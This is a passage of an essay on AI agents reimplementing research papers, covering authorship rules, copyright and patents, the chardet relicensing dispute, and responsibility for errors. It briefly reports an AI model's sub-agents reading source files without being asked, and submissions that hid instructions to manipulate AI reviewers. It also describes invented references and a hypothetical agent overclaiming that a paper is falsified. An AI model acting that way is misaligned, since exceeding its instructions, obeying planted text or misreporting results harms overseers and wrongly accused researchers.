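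The MHCflurry developers released the new version as an ordinary update, so users did not have to choose between two programs. STAR no longer had an active maintainer, so the team that rewrote it gave their version to scverse, a consortium that maintains biological software.

A contributor to FastQC, another quality-control program, rewrote it in a different programming language, producing a version that ran three times as fast. They then used what they had learned to speed up the original by the same factor, so existing users benefited without switching. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues advise anyone planning a rewrite to contact the existing maintainers well before it is ready, to agree on who will handle bug reports, licensing and credit.

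Agents' reimplementations of papers will have the same problem, but worse, because most have no established users and no maintainer to contact. For example, few of the people who filed logbooks in the ICML challenge are likely to keep their code working for long.

### How journals and conferences are responding

Machine-learning conferences have begun to formally include reproductions in their programmes. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), which began in 2018, is now an official track of NeurIPS, with a full day of talks and posters in Sydney on 10 December. The organisers accepted 16 papers, each of which had passed peer review at the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research before a committee checked that it suited the track.

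The best paper award went to Iversen and colleagues' study of AuditOwl, so the track already treats agents as a legitimate way to check papers. One invited talk is about reproducibility "when AI is also the researcher". In two cases, separate teams examined the same original work, so four of the 16 papers give readers a second opinion that most reproductions lack.

The track produced 16 reviewed papers, whereas the ICML challenge produced thousands of logbooks, more than journal reviewers could have read. The challenge used an automated judge, which let contradictory verdicts stand. A venue that wants both volume and reliability will need a way to decide which machine-made reproductions a person should review. STAI-X had people review its agent's findings, which was manageable for a conference with only 36 papers.

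Venues can also change what they reward. Replication Research, a journal run by researchers, publishes both reproductions and replications. Its guidelines, *Submissions*, let authors request results-blind peer review for a reproduction, in which reviewers judge the work without knowing how it came out. A careful attempt that confirms a paper or reaches no clear verdict then has the same chance of publication as one that refutes it.

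## Who is the author of the code, and who owns it

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to implement the leaf-disease paper, and the agent produces a program that reaches 91.6%. She puts the program online and submits a short article about the reproduction to a journal. Another group wrote the paper and devised the method, the agent wrote the code, and the researcher chose the task and wants to sign the article. It is unclear whether anyone owns the program.

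People tend to use the word "authorship" for several questions that have different rules. Citation customs determine who gets credit for the method, and each software project decides how to credit its code. Journals decide who can be listed as an author of an article, and the law determines who can stop others from copying the program.

### Credit for the method and for the code

The leaf group keeps the credit for the method even if the agent's program is faster or tidier, and the researcher gives that credit by citing the group's paper. But the citation can mislead if the agent simplified the method. Anyone who downloads the program under the method's original name may then blame the leaf group for the poor results of something they never proposed.

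Software projects usually record who made each change. The developers of chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text files, include an agent in that record. Many entries in chardet's *Changelog* (2026) end with "Dan Blanchard via Claude". In March, the same entries were still credited to Blanchard alone. According to a note, Blanchard, the maintainer, directed the design, reviewed all the output and takes responsibility for the result. A later entry credits another contributor, Jason Barnett, "via Claude", so one entry can involve a credited contributor, a model that helped with the work and a maintainer who takes responsibility for it.

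The researcher could use the same form in her own repository, but most journals would not let her list the agent in an article's byline.

### The argument against AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes authorship rules that many journals follow, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals on misconduct and related questions. Both reject AI authors, for essentially the same reason:

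1. An author must be accountable for the work.
2. An AI tool cannot be held accountable.
3. Therefore, an AI tool cannot be an author.

The first premise comes from the definition of an author. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author has to meet them all:

- contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting its data;
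- draft the article or review it critically;
- approve the final version;
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that any question about its accuracy or integrity is investigated and resolved.

A byline can help someone get a job or a grant, so it seems fair that the people who benefit from it should also deal with the errors.

For the second premise, ICMJE argues that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". COPE (2023) argues more concretely that an AI tool cannot state whether it has a conflict of interest, or manage copyright and licence agreements, because it is not a legal entity.

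The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them, and the second is hard to reject. Accountability means explaining the work, correcting it and bearing the consequences if it is wrong. An agent can often explain its code and fix a bug, perhaps better than a researcher who has never read the program. But it has no job, money or reputation to lose. It may also be unavailable when someone has questions, since SAI's audit found four papers that relied on models their providers had since withdrawn. The company that sells the model could in principle accept responsibility by contract, but then the company would be accountable, not the model.

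The first premise is easier to dispute because it is a decision about what a byline should mean. ICMJE's own rules sometimes separate credit from responsibility. A colleague who analyses the data but never approves the final draft is credited for the analysis in the acknowledgements and doesn't have to answer for the article. A journal could also separate them on the byline, by listing every contributor and marking those who accept responsibility.

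Listing the agent as an author would change less than it might seem. ICMJE asks authors to describe in the methods section how they used AI for analysis, so readers can learn there what the agent did. The agent loses nothing by being left off the byline, because a model has no career to advance. But the omission misleads readers who look only at the byline and credit the researcher with work she didn't do.

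The argument excludes the agent without showing that the researcher qualifies, which is a more awkward problem for the journals. She probably meets the first condition if she chose the paper for a reason, decided which claims to test and interpreted the results, but probably not if she just pasted in the PDF and uploaded whatever came back. An article may therefore have no one who meets all four conditions, and a journal that follows ICMJE's rules would then have no author to name.

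ICMJE's guidance has become firmer since AI tools became common. In its January update, ICMJE (2026) announced a new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which tells authors not to list or cite an AI tool as an author. It also makes people responsible for crediting the sources an AI tool drew on and for obtaining any necessary permissions, which matters for code as well as text.

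Researchers can publish heavily automated work under these rules. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system of the same name, built around coding agents, that automated parts of a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard training procedure. The researchers checked and edited the manuscript before submitting it to the ALIFE 2026 conference, which accepted it for a main talk. They describe the system as a tool and keep responsibility for the methods and claims.

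### A conference that required AI authors

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and allowed people as co-authors. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes one team's submission, calls Agents4Science the first venue to require AI authorship.

The organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that they accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions. About 73% of the accepted papers named a single model as the AI author, and the rest named several. Most teams used general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, while 16.7% of accepted papers used a specialised research agent.

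Each team also had to estimate how much of the work AI had done at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing the results and writing the paper. Teams put the AI's share at 95% or more at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve more human input. That may be true, but 14.9% is only about seven papers, too few to rule out chance. The estimates were also self-reported, and teams submitting to a conference for AI-led research had a reason to estimate the AI's share generously.

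People contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental designs, while AI systems had more autonomy in the analysis and writing. If the same was true of the leaf reproduction, the researcher's strongest claim to authorship would be that they decided what to test.

Listing an AI system as first author did not make it accountable. An automated check searched the web for every reference and found at least one with no match in about 56% of submissions. A missing match doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but participants complained of invented references. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that human co-authors need to check the references. Human co-authors also gave the talks on the 14 highlighted papers. The organisers did not accept two submissions that contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and any further penalty could only have affected the people involved.

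The conference therefore supports part of the objection to ICMJE's rule, because it shows that a venue can credit an AI system prominently while people carry the responsibility. It also produced a public record of who did what, which is rare. Bianchi and colleagues point out that researchers often hide their use of AI, and they recommend that journals adopt a similar stage-by-stage checklist. A journal could do that without changing its byline rules. However, Chen and colleagues found many mismatches in the submissions, so the checklist didn't make the papers reliable.

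### What a software journal now rewards

The researcher might prefer to publish the program itself. The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) aims to give developers of research software the kind of credit other academics get for articles. For about five years it required "substantial scholarly effort", and its benchmark was roughly three months of a developer's time.

In January 2026 the journal changed its criteria. Smith, in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future*, explains that work which used to take three months can now take three days or even three hours. The amount of code no longer shows how much thought went into a project, so the editors look for other evidence:

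- *Research impact*: other researchers use the software, or there is a credible case that they soon will.
- *Design thinking*: the developers can explain the trade-offs they considered and why they chose the structure they did.
- *Open practice*: the project has tests, documentation and a clear way for others to contribute.
- *Development history*: the public record shows the software improving over time, ideally in response to its users.

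A project developed in private needs at least six months of public history to be eligible. Authors may use AI as long as they can show the human work.

An overnight implementation of the leaf paper would almost certainly fail these tests, because it has no users or history and JOSS excludes short-lived, single-use code. The researcher could qualify later if she turned the program into a library that other groups used. By then she would have made many of the decisions that JOSS is meant to reward.

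The new criteria are harder to fake than a large amount of code, but they still have weaknesses. An agent can spread its changes over six months as easily as it can make them in a night. Reports from outside users are better evidence, which JOSS values but does not require. The rule on public history also delays developers who did careful work in private, with or without AI. The editors acknowledge that some submissions already waiting for review no longer fit the journal's scope.

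### Copyright in the code and patents on the method

Copyright protects a program's code as written but not the method it carries out, so the leaf group cannot use copyright to stop others from implementing their paper. For example, anyone may write code that computes the elastic weight consolidation penalty, but copying another programmer's file that computes it generally requires permission.

The boundary is less clear for larger programs, because copyright can also cover how their parts fit together. US courts use a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 case that Blanchard discusses in his account of the chardet rewrite. A court first sets aside everything copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, standard programming idioms and whatever the problem dictates. It then compares what is left, which may be almost nothing for two short programs that implement the same formula.

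PaperCompiler copies long prompt templates word for word from papers. Copyright may cover a long template like any other text, so publishing it with the code could require permission.

A patent, unlike copyright, can cover the method itself. If the leaf group had patented their training method, the researcher's program might infringe it even if neither she nor the agent had seen the group's code. Publishing the paper would not have ruled out a US patent, since inventors have a year after publication to apply. Applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so a search at the time of the reproduction could miss one. A mathematical formula alone does not qualify for a US patent, but a technical process that uses one may.

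| | Copyright in the leaf group's code | Patent on the leaf method |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The program as written, including some of its structure | The process, whoever programs it |
| The agent writes new code from the paper alone | No infringement | Possible infringement |
| The agent repeats the group's code from memory | Possible infringement | Possible infringement |
| The researcher runs the group's released code | Allowed if the licence permits it | Allowed if the licence also covers patents |

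If a method is patented, someone who uses an independent implementation can be in a weaker legal position than someone who uses the original program. Google, for instance, obtained a US patent on word2vec in 2015. It had released the word2vec program under the Apache licence, which gives users of that program permission under the contributors' patents. Someone who writes a new program from the paper does not automatically receive that permission. Few patent owners are likely to sue over an academic reproduction, but a company that sells a product built on one has more reason to check for patents.

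### Whether anyone owns the agent's code

Under US law the researcher may own little or none of the program. Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in an image, listing his AI system as its only author, and the Copyright Office refused. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case, which left in place a lower court's decision in the Office's favour. The legal blog *FOSSLaw* stresses that this decision is narrow. It allows the Office to refuse a work whose only listed author is a machine, but it does not settle how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI for it to qualify for copyright.

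The US Copyright Office concluded in a 2025 report that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to be its author, though a person can own the parts they write themselves or arrange creatively. A researcher who gave the agent a single instruction probably has no copyright in the code. If she rewrote the training loop by hand, she may own that part, or her employer may, depending on her contract.

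Without copyright, others could copy the program freely in the United States, and she could not enforce a licence that requires them to credit her or share their changes. This may not matter much for a reproduction, because its purpose is to let others check a result, and academics are still expected to cite the work they use. It matters more to projects that redistribute software and need to know its legal status. In a discussion that Beasley (2026) began on the legal mailing list of Fedora, a version of Linux, one participant doubted that public-domain status in the United States would help in the European Union. The participant also reported that the project behind OpenBSD, another operating system, was declining such code while the code's licence remained in doubt.

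Weinberg (2026) suggests that programmers could learn from makers of open-source hardware, who have long shared designs that intellectual property law only partly protects.

### When a model repeats code it has seen

The agent might also repeat a substantial part of the leaf group's program from memory. Publishing the result could then infringe the group's copyright, even if the researcher never opened their repository. If the program has a permissive licence, she may only need to include a notice, but a public repository with no licence gives her no general right to republish its code.

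Blanchard tested what Claude remembered of chardet by asking it to describe the library without searching the web or running commands. Claude explained in detail how the library tests whether a byte sequence is valid in a given encoding, but it left out several components, got one formula wrong and invented names for states that are only numbered in the code. Blanchard concludes that Claude's memory was far from a reliable copy. The test gives evidence of what Claude knew of the design, but a model that makes mistakes when describing a program might still repeat some of its lines when writing a similar one.

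Recent court decisions leave this risk with the user. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of certain claims against GitHub by programmers who said its coding assistant had reproduced their code without its copyright notices. As *FOSSLaw* reports, those claims were brought under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, so the ruling does not give users permission to publish copied code. Later that month another appeals court ruled that training an AI system on copyrighted material was not fair use in a case where the system did not generate content and competed with the source of the material. That decision concerns the companies that train models more than the people who use them.

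The researcher can reduce the risk by comparing the finished program with the leaf group's released code, then removing or crediting any passage the agent copied. If she makes the comparison only after the agent has stopped work, the agent still has to build the method from the paper.

### The chardet dispute

The best-known argument over code rewritten by an agent began on 2 March 2026, the day of the Supreme Court's decision, when Blanchard released version 7.0.0 of chardet. He had rewritten the library with Claude in five days. It has about 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by translating a Mozilla program into Python, and released it under the LGPL, which lets any program use the library but requires modified versions of the library to stay under the same terms. Those terms had kept chardet out of Python's standard library in 2015. Blanchard released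 the new version under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the notice stays with the code.

Pilgrim, who had left public life online in 2011, returned two days after the release to object. Corbet (2026) quotes both men in *The relicensing of chardet*. Pilgrim argued that modified LGPL code must remain under the LGPL, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers knew the original so well. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

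He pointed out that this was not a *clean-room* implementation. In a clean room, one team studies the original program and writes a specification, and another team that has never seen the program writes a new one from the specification. Blanchard accepted that no such separation had existed, since he had maintained chardet for more than a decade. But he described the clean room as a means of producing an independent program, and he believed he could show that his program was independent by measuring the result.

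Blanchard's main evidence came from JPlag, a tool that detects plagiarism in code even when someone has renamed the variables. Version 7.0.0 as a whole had a maximum similarity of 1.3% to the previous release, while that release had a maximum of 80% to its own predecessor. Blanchard printed all three matches that JPlag found in the new version. They were routine import statements, the set-up for a command-line tool and a list of language codes that happened to resemble some unrelated settings.

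In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard wrote that the work had started with no access to the old source code. But the transcripts he later published show that Claude read three old files at his request. Blanchard had written those almost entirely himself. Claude's sub-agents also read a central 567-line file without being asked. Blanchard reports that 32 of its lines were Pilgrim's, and Claude had already written the new detection engine by then. He concedes that he should have set stricter limits.

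Corbet sees a problem with relying on similarity scores. If a model translated chardet into another programming language, the score would be very low, but most people would still consider the translation a derived work. Blanchard answers this better by comparing the two designs. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score. The new one passes the text through twelve steps that gradually eliminate possible encodings, whereas a translation would have kept the old structure.

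Richard Fontana of Red Hat, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, largely sided with Blanchard. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, quotes him as seeing no basis for requiring the LGPL. Nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from the earlier versions in the new one. On the Fedora list, Fontana also questioned Blanchard's decision to put an MIT licence on code that was almost entirely AI-generated and so might have no copyright to license. Blanchard then switched to 0BSD, which requires nothing of users, not even attribution. If the code turns out to have no copyright, he will have given up very little by switching.

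In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright. But she thinks the name may have been a mistake, because Blanchard described the program as independent of chardet while releasing it as the next version of chardet. Blanchard agrees that a new name would have avoided most of the controversy. He kept the old one so that existing users would get a faster and more accurate program without having to switch. By keeping it, he also gained for the new code the trust and users that he and Pilgrim had earned with the old code.

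No court has ruled on the dispute. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, posting as bkuhn, said his organisation would publish an analysis but would take a long time to do so, and advised commercial users to consult a lawyer in the meantime. Development of the rewritten version has continued, and NewReleases' *pypi chardet 7.6.0* lists further improvements. The project now describes every release from version 7 onwards as non-derivative. Blanchard has also restored Pilgrim's lost early changes to the chardet repository as a historical record.

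Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that the developers who brought Linux to recent Apple computers have moved from the MIT licence to the stricter GPL after noticing rewrites of this kind. The GPL will help them against anyone who copies or adapts their code but, if Fontana's reasoning is right, not against a rewrite that keeps none of it.

### How working from a paper differs

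The researcher with the leaf paper is in a stronger position than Blanchard was. She may never have seen the leaf group's code, while he had worked on chardet for over a decade. The paper also resembles a clean-room specification, because the leaf group wrote it and the agent builds the program from it without access to the original code. The comparison fails if the model saw the group's repository during training, which is less likely for a new paper. She also has no reason to present her program as the group's next release.

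A closer parallel appeared in autumn 2026, when Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) described how the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to build open-source replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop. He presents them as clean-room versions, and so far they reproduce only some of the originals' features. Copyright in code never prevented a competitor from writing a different program with the same functions, so the article goes too far in treating such projects as the end of copyright for software. The cost of writing such a program used to protect companies like Adobe, and agents are reducing that cost.

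Many agents that implement papers openly copy code from other projects, which creates a licensing problem that gets less attention than memorised code. PaperRepro takes much of its first drafts from other projects, and several other systems also retrieve related code. If a borrowed file is under the GPL, the researcher may have to release the whole combined program under the GPL, and if a file has no licence, she may not be able to publish the program at all. A provenance record listing the source and licence of each borrowed file would let her find these problems before publishing.

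## Who must answer for the code

A researcher who has no copyright in the program her agent wrote may still have to answer for what it does. Suppose she has devised a method for spotting diseased leaves and wants to compare it with the leaf group's method. Her agent implements the group's method from the paper, and she runs both programs on the same photographs. Her program scores 90% and the agent's version of the group's method scores 87%, so she publishes an article reporting a three-point advantage.

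Because of a bug, the agent's program corrects the brightness of the training photographs but not of the test photographs, which lowers the leaf method's score by five points. With a correct program, the leaf method would have scored 92%, and her method would have come second.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Someone who asks who is responsible for this error may be asking any of four questions:

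- *Who caused it?* The agent wrote the faulty step, but the researcher's instructions and a vague sentence in the leaf paper may have contributed. A cause does not have to be a person.
- *Who is to blame?* People are to blame only if they did something wrong, or neglected something they should have done, and could have known better.
- *Who must explain and correct it?* This duty does not depend on fault. If the leaf group asks why its method scored only 87%, the researcher has to find out and publish a correction, even if she was careful.
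- *Who is legally liable?* A court may order someone to pay compensation, depending on the law and any contract. Liability can exist without blame, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake.

For journals, accountability mainly means that authors must explain and correct their work. It does not imply that they are to blame for every error.

All four questions concern an error that has already happened. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) also lists "active responsibility", roughly a duty to prevent harm, among the forms of responsibility that can be missing when software acts with some autonomy. The party best placed to prevent a type of bug may not be to blame for any particular instance of it.

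### The rule that submitters answer for everything

Journals, conferences and software communities have mostly adopted the rule that whoever submits work answers for all of it, however they made it. At JOSS, submitting authors "bear complete responsibility for accuracy, originality, licensing compliance" and for meeting legal and ethical standards.

In *Navigating LLMs in Open Source*, Wasser, Brown and colleagues (2025) tell submitters to pyOpenSci, a community that reviews scientific software written in Python, that "you take responsibility for the quality, correctness, and provenance of all code". They want submitters to understand the code, to have tested it and to be able to maintain it. Edmunds, in *Responsible use of AI in research software*, a guide from Britain's Software Sustainability Institute, uses nearly the same words and extends the responsibility to the results the code produces.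 *Software Review in the Era of AI*, from rOpenSci, the equivalent community for R, asks authors who used AI tools to affirm that they have carefully reviewed everything the tools generated.

The machine-learning conferences have similar rules. ICML told authors in 2026 that they "must take full responsibility for all content in their paper". NeurIPS (2026) makes authors responsible for "the entire content of the paper, including all text, figures, and references". The list doesn't mention code, but a wrong score in a table would be part of the content no matter what produced it. For its 2026 conference, ICLR considered the extreme case of a language model producing an entire piece of research and concluded that "we still require a human author for accountability".

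The preprint server arXiv has gone further by adding a penalty. Its authors were already fully responsible for their papers, however they had generated the contents. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, restated that rule and announced a one-year ban for violations, 404 Media reported. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence". Dietterich's examples, as listed by The Next Web, are references to publications that do not exist, a chatbot's leftover remarks to the user, and placeholder data that the authors never replaced. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Even if arXiv could enforce the ban perfectly, it would miss the brightness bug, because an article based on that bug could still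 read well.

The rules differ more in what authors must disclose about AI-written code. ACM's revised policy, reprinted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, no longer requires authors to disclose AI help with writing, but its disclosure requirement still covers coding. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which is newer than its 2026 rules, requires authors to disclose LLM use for some research tasks and recommends it for others.

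| Venue | Disclosure of AI-written code |
|---|---|
| JOSS | Required, with the tool, its version and where the authors used it |
| pyOpenSci | Required, in the readme file and at the top of the relevant modules |
| rOpenSci | Required, in the submission form |
| ACM | Required in detail in the methods section, if the code bears directly on the conclusions |
| ICLR, newer policy | Required for "implement methods", recommended for "create or edit software code" |
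| NeurIPS 2026 | Required only if AI is an important, original or non-standard part of the approach, and not for "basic code assistance" |
| ICML 2026 | Encouraged for notable uses |

It is unclear how some of these rules apply to the agent's version of the leaf method. Under ICLR's policy, the agent's work counts as both implementing a method and creating software code. At NeurIPS, writing a whole baseline is more than basic assistance, but a baseline is hardly an original part of the approach, so an author could reasonably say nothing about the agent.

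### When the submitter cannot judge the code

The rule is practical because it ensures there is always someone to ask. It is fair only if the researcher chose to publish, could have checked the code, and understands it.

She chose to publish, and that is enough to give her a duty to explain and correct the work, because putting her name to a score invited other people to rely on it. The assumption that someone chose to publish is weaker for a student whose supervisor demanded ten baselines by the end of the week, or for a co-author who only took the photographs.

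She could have checked the code without reading it, by comparing the agent's 87% accuracy with the result in the paper she was citing. The leaf paper reports 92% on the same photographs, and if accuracy varies between runs as little as in the earlier examples, chance would almost never produce a five-point gap. Reading all of the code would take 20 hours if the program has 6,000 lines and she can review 300 lines an hour.

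The researcher who must answer for the code often doesn't understand it. Edmunds points out that most researchers know enough English to edit and take responsibility for AI-written text, but even those who know their discipline well may be unable to tell exactly what AI-written code does. He also cites an analysis of open-source projects in which AI-generated code introduced 1.7 times as many defects, though newer models may do better.

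Guidance from software communities shows how hard this problem is to solve. In rOpenSci's example of a helpful disclosure, authors admit that they have limited skill in C and that a language model wrote most of their C code, so reviewers would know to look closely at the tests for that part. But the same authors have to affirm that they reviewed the code carefully, and people who don't know C well are likely to miss many of its errors. rOpenSci also doesn't want its volunteer reviewers to check the code for them, because its reviews are supposed to be about decisions the authors made.

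Wasser and colleagues take a stricter view and class algorithm implementations as high-risk, partly because a model may repeat licensed code. They also argue that anyone who understands an algorithm well enough to review the code thoroughly can often write it themselves. They therefore advise researchers to use the model to learn about the algorithm and then write their own version. If researchers followed that advice, few would use agents to implement papers.

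Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, sets a more workable standard. He argues that responsible authors need *authorial warrant*, the capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims in their part of the work. They must evaluate delegated work in a way that suits the task, but they don't need to be able to produce it from scratch. For programming, he suggests code review, tests and comparison with reference data. The researcher can meet this standard without knowing how every function works, but she must know what score the leaf method should get and why hers is lower.

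Long before agents existed, researchers relied on other people's libraries and their students' scripts, and in a large collaboration perhaps nobody could explain the whole paper. Mirończuk takes this last point from the philosopher Neil Levy, and concludes that each contributor should answer for particular claims instead of the whole paper. When an agent writes the code, there may be no person to ask about it. A student can usually recall why they skipped a step, but an agent asked about an old session may only be able to offer a plausible guess, unless someone saved the record.

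The objection therefore weakens the case for blaming the researcher more than it weakens the case for making her answer for the code. If she cannot explain or test the code, the rule implies that she should find a colleague who can before she publishes. This is hard for researchers without access to a programmer, but without the rule the leaf group would bear the consequences of the error, though it had no say in the matter.

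### Blaming nobody, or the wrong person

Some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves blame for what a learning machine does. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is held responsible for its effects. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that this is unfair when the machine learns, because neither can then predict its behaviour, even in principle. He says society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that for some harms nobody is responsible in the traditional sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his argument as part of a wider problem, that more complex systems make it harder to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

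One reply is that prediction matters for blame but much less for the other kinds of responsibility. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accept limits to predicting what a learning robot will do, and discuss moral responsibility and liability as matters of policy that people can shape. Under one familiar policy, an employer has to pay for an employee's unforeseeable mistake. Similarly, a journal can require an author to correct an error she could not have foreseen.

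Matthias's argument also fits research code less well than it fits robots. A robot's unexpected movement can injure someone immediately, whereas an agent's program does no harm to the leaf group until somebody publishes the result. The researcher could not predict what the agent would write, but she could test the finished program as often as she liked. It is more plausible that nobody is to blame when an agent publishes its own results before anyone has looked at them, or when no reasonable test would have found the bug.

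Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that this debate repeats older disagreements about responsibility, especially about the importance of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Suppose everyone in the leaf case had been careful and the bug had still got through. Someone who thinks being responsible means being a fitting target for resentment would see a gap, because there would be nobody to resent, but someone who cares mainly about who should explain and fix the error would not.

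Another danger is that people blame whoever is nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and in these cases a human operator absorbed the blame. The published version (Elish, 2019) describes how attention shifted away from the automated parts, and from the people who controlled them, towards operators "who possess only limited knowledge, capacity, or control".

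The two worries are compatible, because people often assign blame even when nobody deserves much of it. A rule that the submitter answers for everything could make the submitter a crumple zone if venues, employers and model developers treated it as settling their own responsibilities too. Unlike an operator in an emergency, the researcher can spend another week on the comparison, unless her supervisor or a deadline prevents it.

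### A faulty baseline

The researcher bears most of the responsibility for the false three-point advantage. She caused the harm by publishing the comparison, and she is to blame because she did not check the score against the published 92%. She would be less to blame if she had first run the agent's program on the original photographs and then used new ones, for which no published score existed. Either way, she has to rerun the comparison and tell readers that the result has reversed. She may have to retract the article if the advantage was its main claim.

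Her co-authors share some of these duties. ACM holds all named authors accountable for problematic content, and it may retract the whole article. It makes sense to hold them all responsible for correcting the article, since they all benefited from its claim, but it makes less sense to blame them all for the mistake. The colleague who took the photographs had little chance of noticing an error in the brightness correction.

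The leaf group may have contributed to the bug by leaving the brightness step out of its paper. If so, it should correct the description, but the omission would not make it responsible for a comparison it never saw. It should also answer questions about the method if it can, since Raff's experience suggests that such replies make a large difference.

The model's developer sold a tool that made a mistake, as every coding tool sometimes does. The developer would be more to blame if it knew the agent often made this type of error and did not warn users, or if it advertised that the agent's work needed no checking. The developer is also in the best position to prevent future errors, because one improvement to the model reaches every user.

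What the researcher and the developer legally owe each other depends largely on their contract. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compares the terms of service of widely used coding tools and observes that, in practice, these terms define who is accountable for the code. Providers commonly offer the output without a warranty, so the researcher could probably not recover much from the developer. But the leaf group never agreed to those terms, so the contract cannot settle what the researcher or the developer owes the group. A lawsuit is unlikely in any case, unless perhaps a company used the false comparison to sell a product.

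The platform that hosts the code has a smaller role. It can require a person to approve an agent's changes before they join the project, and it can record who approved them. However, Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, studied 121 documents about coding agents and found that platform controls and providers' terms settle responsibility without referring to each other. If the researcher clicked "approve" without running a test, the platform's record would show that she approved the changes but not whether she had checked them.

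The journal or conference that accepted the article must publish the correction, and would be to blame if it ignored the leaf group's complaint. Its reviewers, without opening the code, could have asked why a baseline scored five points below its published result. A venue can reasonably make authors responsible for their code, but its reviewers must still read the reported numbers.

### A sound paper labelled "falsified"

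Suppose someone else runs an agent on the leaf paper for a public challenge like the one on ICML's papers. The agent makes the same brightness error, gets 87%, and reports in its logbook that the published 92% is wrong. An automated judge accepts the logbook because a real run produced the number. The challenge's website then displays "falsified" beside the title of a sound paper.

A single failed run by a typical agent does not justify the label "falsified", because by the earlier calculation most of such an agent's failures concern sound claims. The word is also ambiguous. Philosophers of science use "falsify" to mean showing that a claim is false, but in research ethics it means tampering with data. Under ICLR's code of ethics, for instance, researchers must not "fabricate or falsify data". A hiring committee that saw the label might think the leaf group had committed fraud.

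The rule about submitters is less helpful here because it is unclear who submitted the label. A participant filed the logbook, a language model judged it, and the organisers' website published the judgment as a statement about the paper.

The participant has to answer for the logbook, because they claimed more than their evidence showed, which was that one program had scored 87%. They should provide the code and run record so that others can find the bug. But if the challenge awarded points for judging a claim falsified and none for judging it inconclusive, as a commenter reported of the ICML challenge, the participant had a reason to choose the stronger verdict.

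The organisers, who run the platform in this case, bear more responsibility for the label. They chose the label's wording, the judge and the scoring, and they decided that a single logbook could change what the public sees about a paper. They can also remove the label immediately. If they answered the leaf group's complaint by saying that a user had filed the logbook, they would be shifting the blame for their own decisions onto the participant.

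The leaf group was harmed, though it may again have contributed to the problem by leaving out the brightness step. It should not have to prove its innocence, but it will have to spend time finding a bug in a stranger's code. A student on the job market cannot ignore a label like this, though well-known researchers may be able to.

The developer may have supplied both the agent and the judge, but the organisers chose to rely on the judge without human review. The developer therefore bears little of the blame unless it promoted the model as able to decide whether papers are right.

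The conference that published the leaf paper did not create the label either. It should not investigate the authors or change the paper's status until a person has confirmed the finding. If the conference lets the challenge use its name, it also gives the verdicts more authority, and it could require a fair procedure in return.

The leaf group could sue for defamation. Its chances would depend on the country and on whether readers would take "falsified" as an accusation of fraud. Few researchers have the money or patience for such a case, so a good correction procedure would probably protect them better than the law.

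### What disclosure achieves

The main proposals for preventing or repairing these errors would affect the two cases differently:

| Remedy | Faulty baseline | False label |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Reviewers know which code to question | Little effect, because everyone knows that agents did the work |
| A named person for each claim | Someone has to be able to explain the 87% | Someone has to put their name to the verdict |
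| Provenance records | The leaf group can trace the missing step | Readers can see what the run tested |
| Human review in proportion to the stakes | A person checks the main comparison | A person checks each falsification before it appears |
| A right of reply | The leaf group sees its score before publication | The leaf group can answer before the label appears |

Disclosure is the remedy venues rely on most and the one with the most evidence. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that 35 of 65 leading computer-science conferences had a policy on disclosing AI use. Using a language model to search for disclosures, the study found them in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

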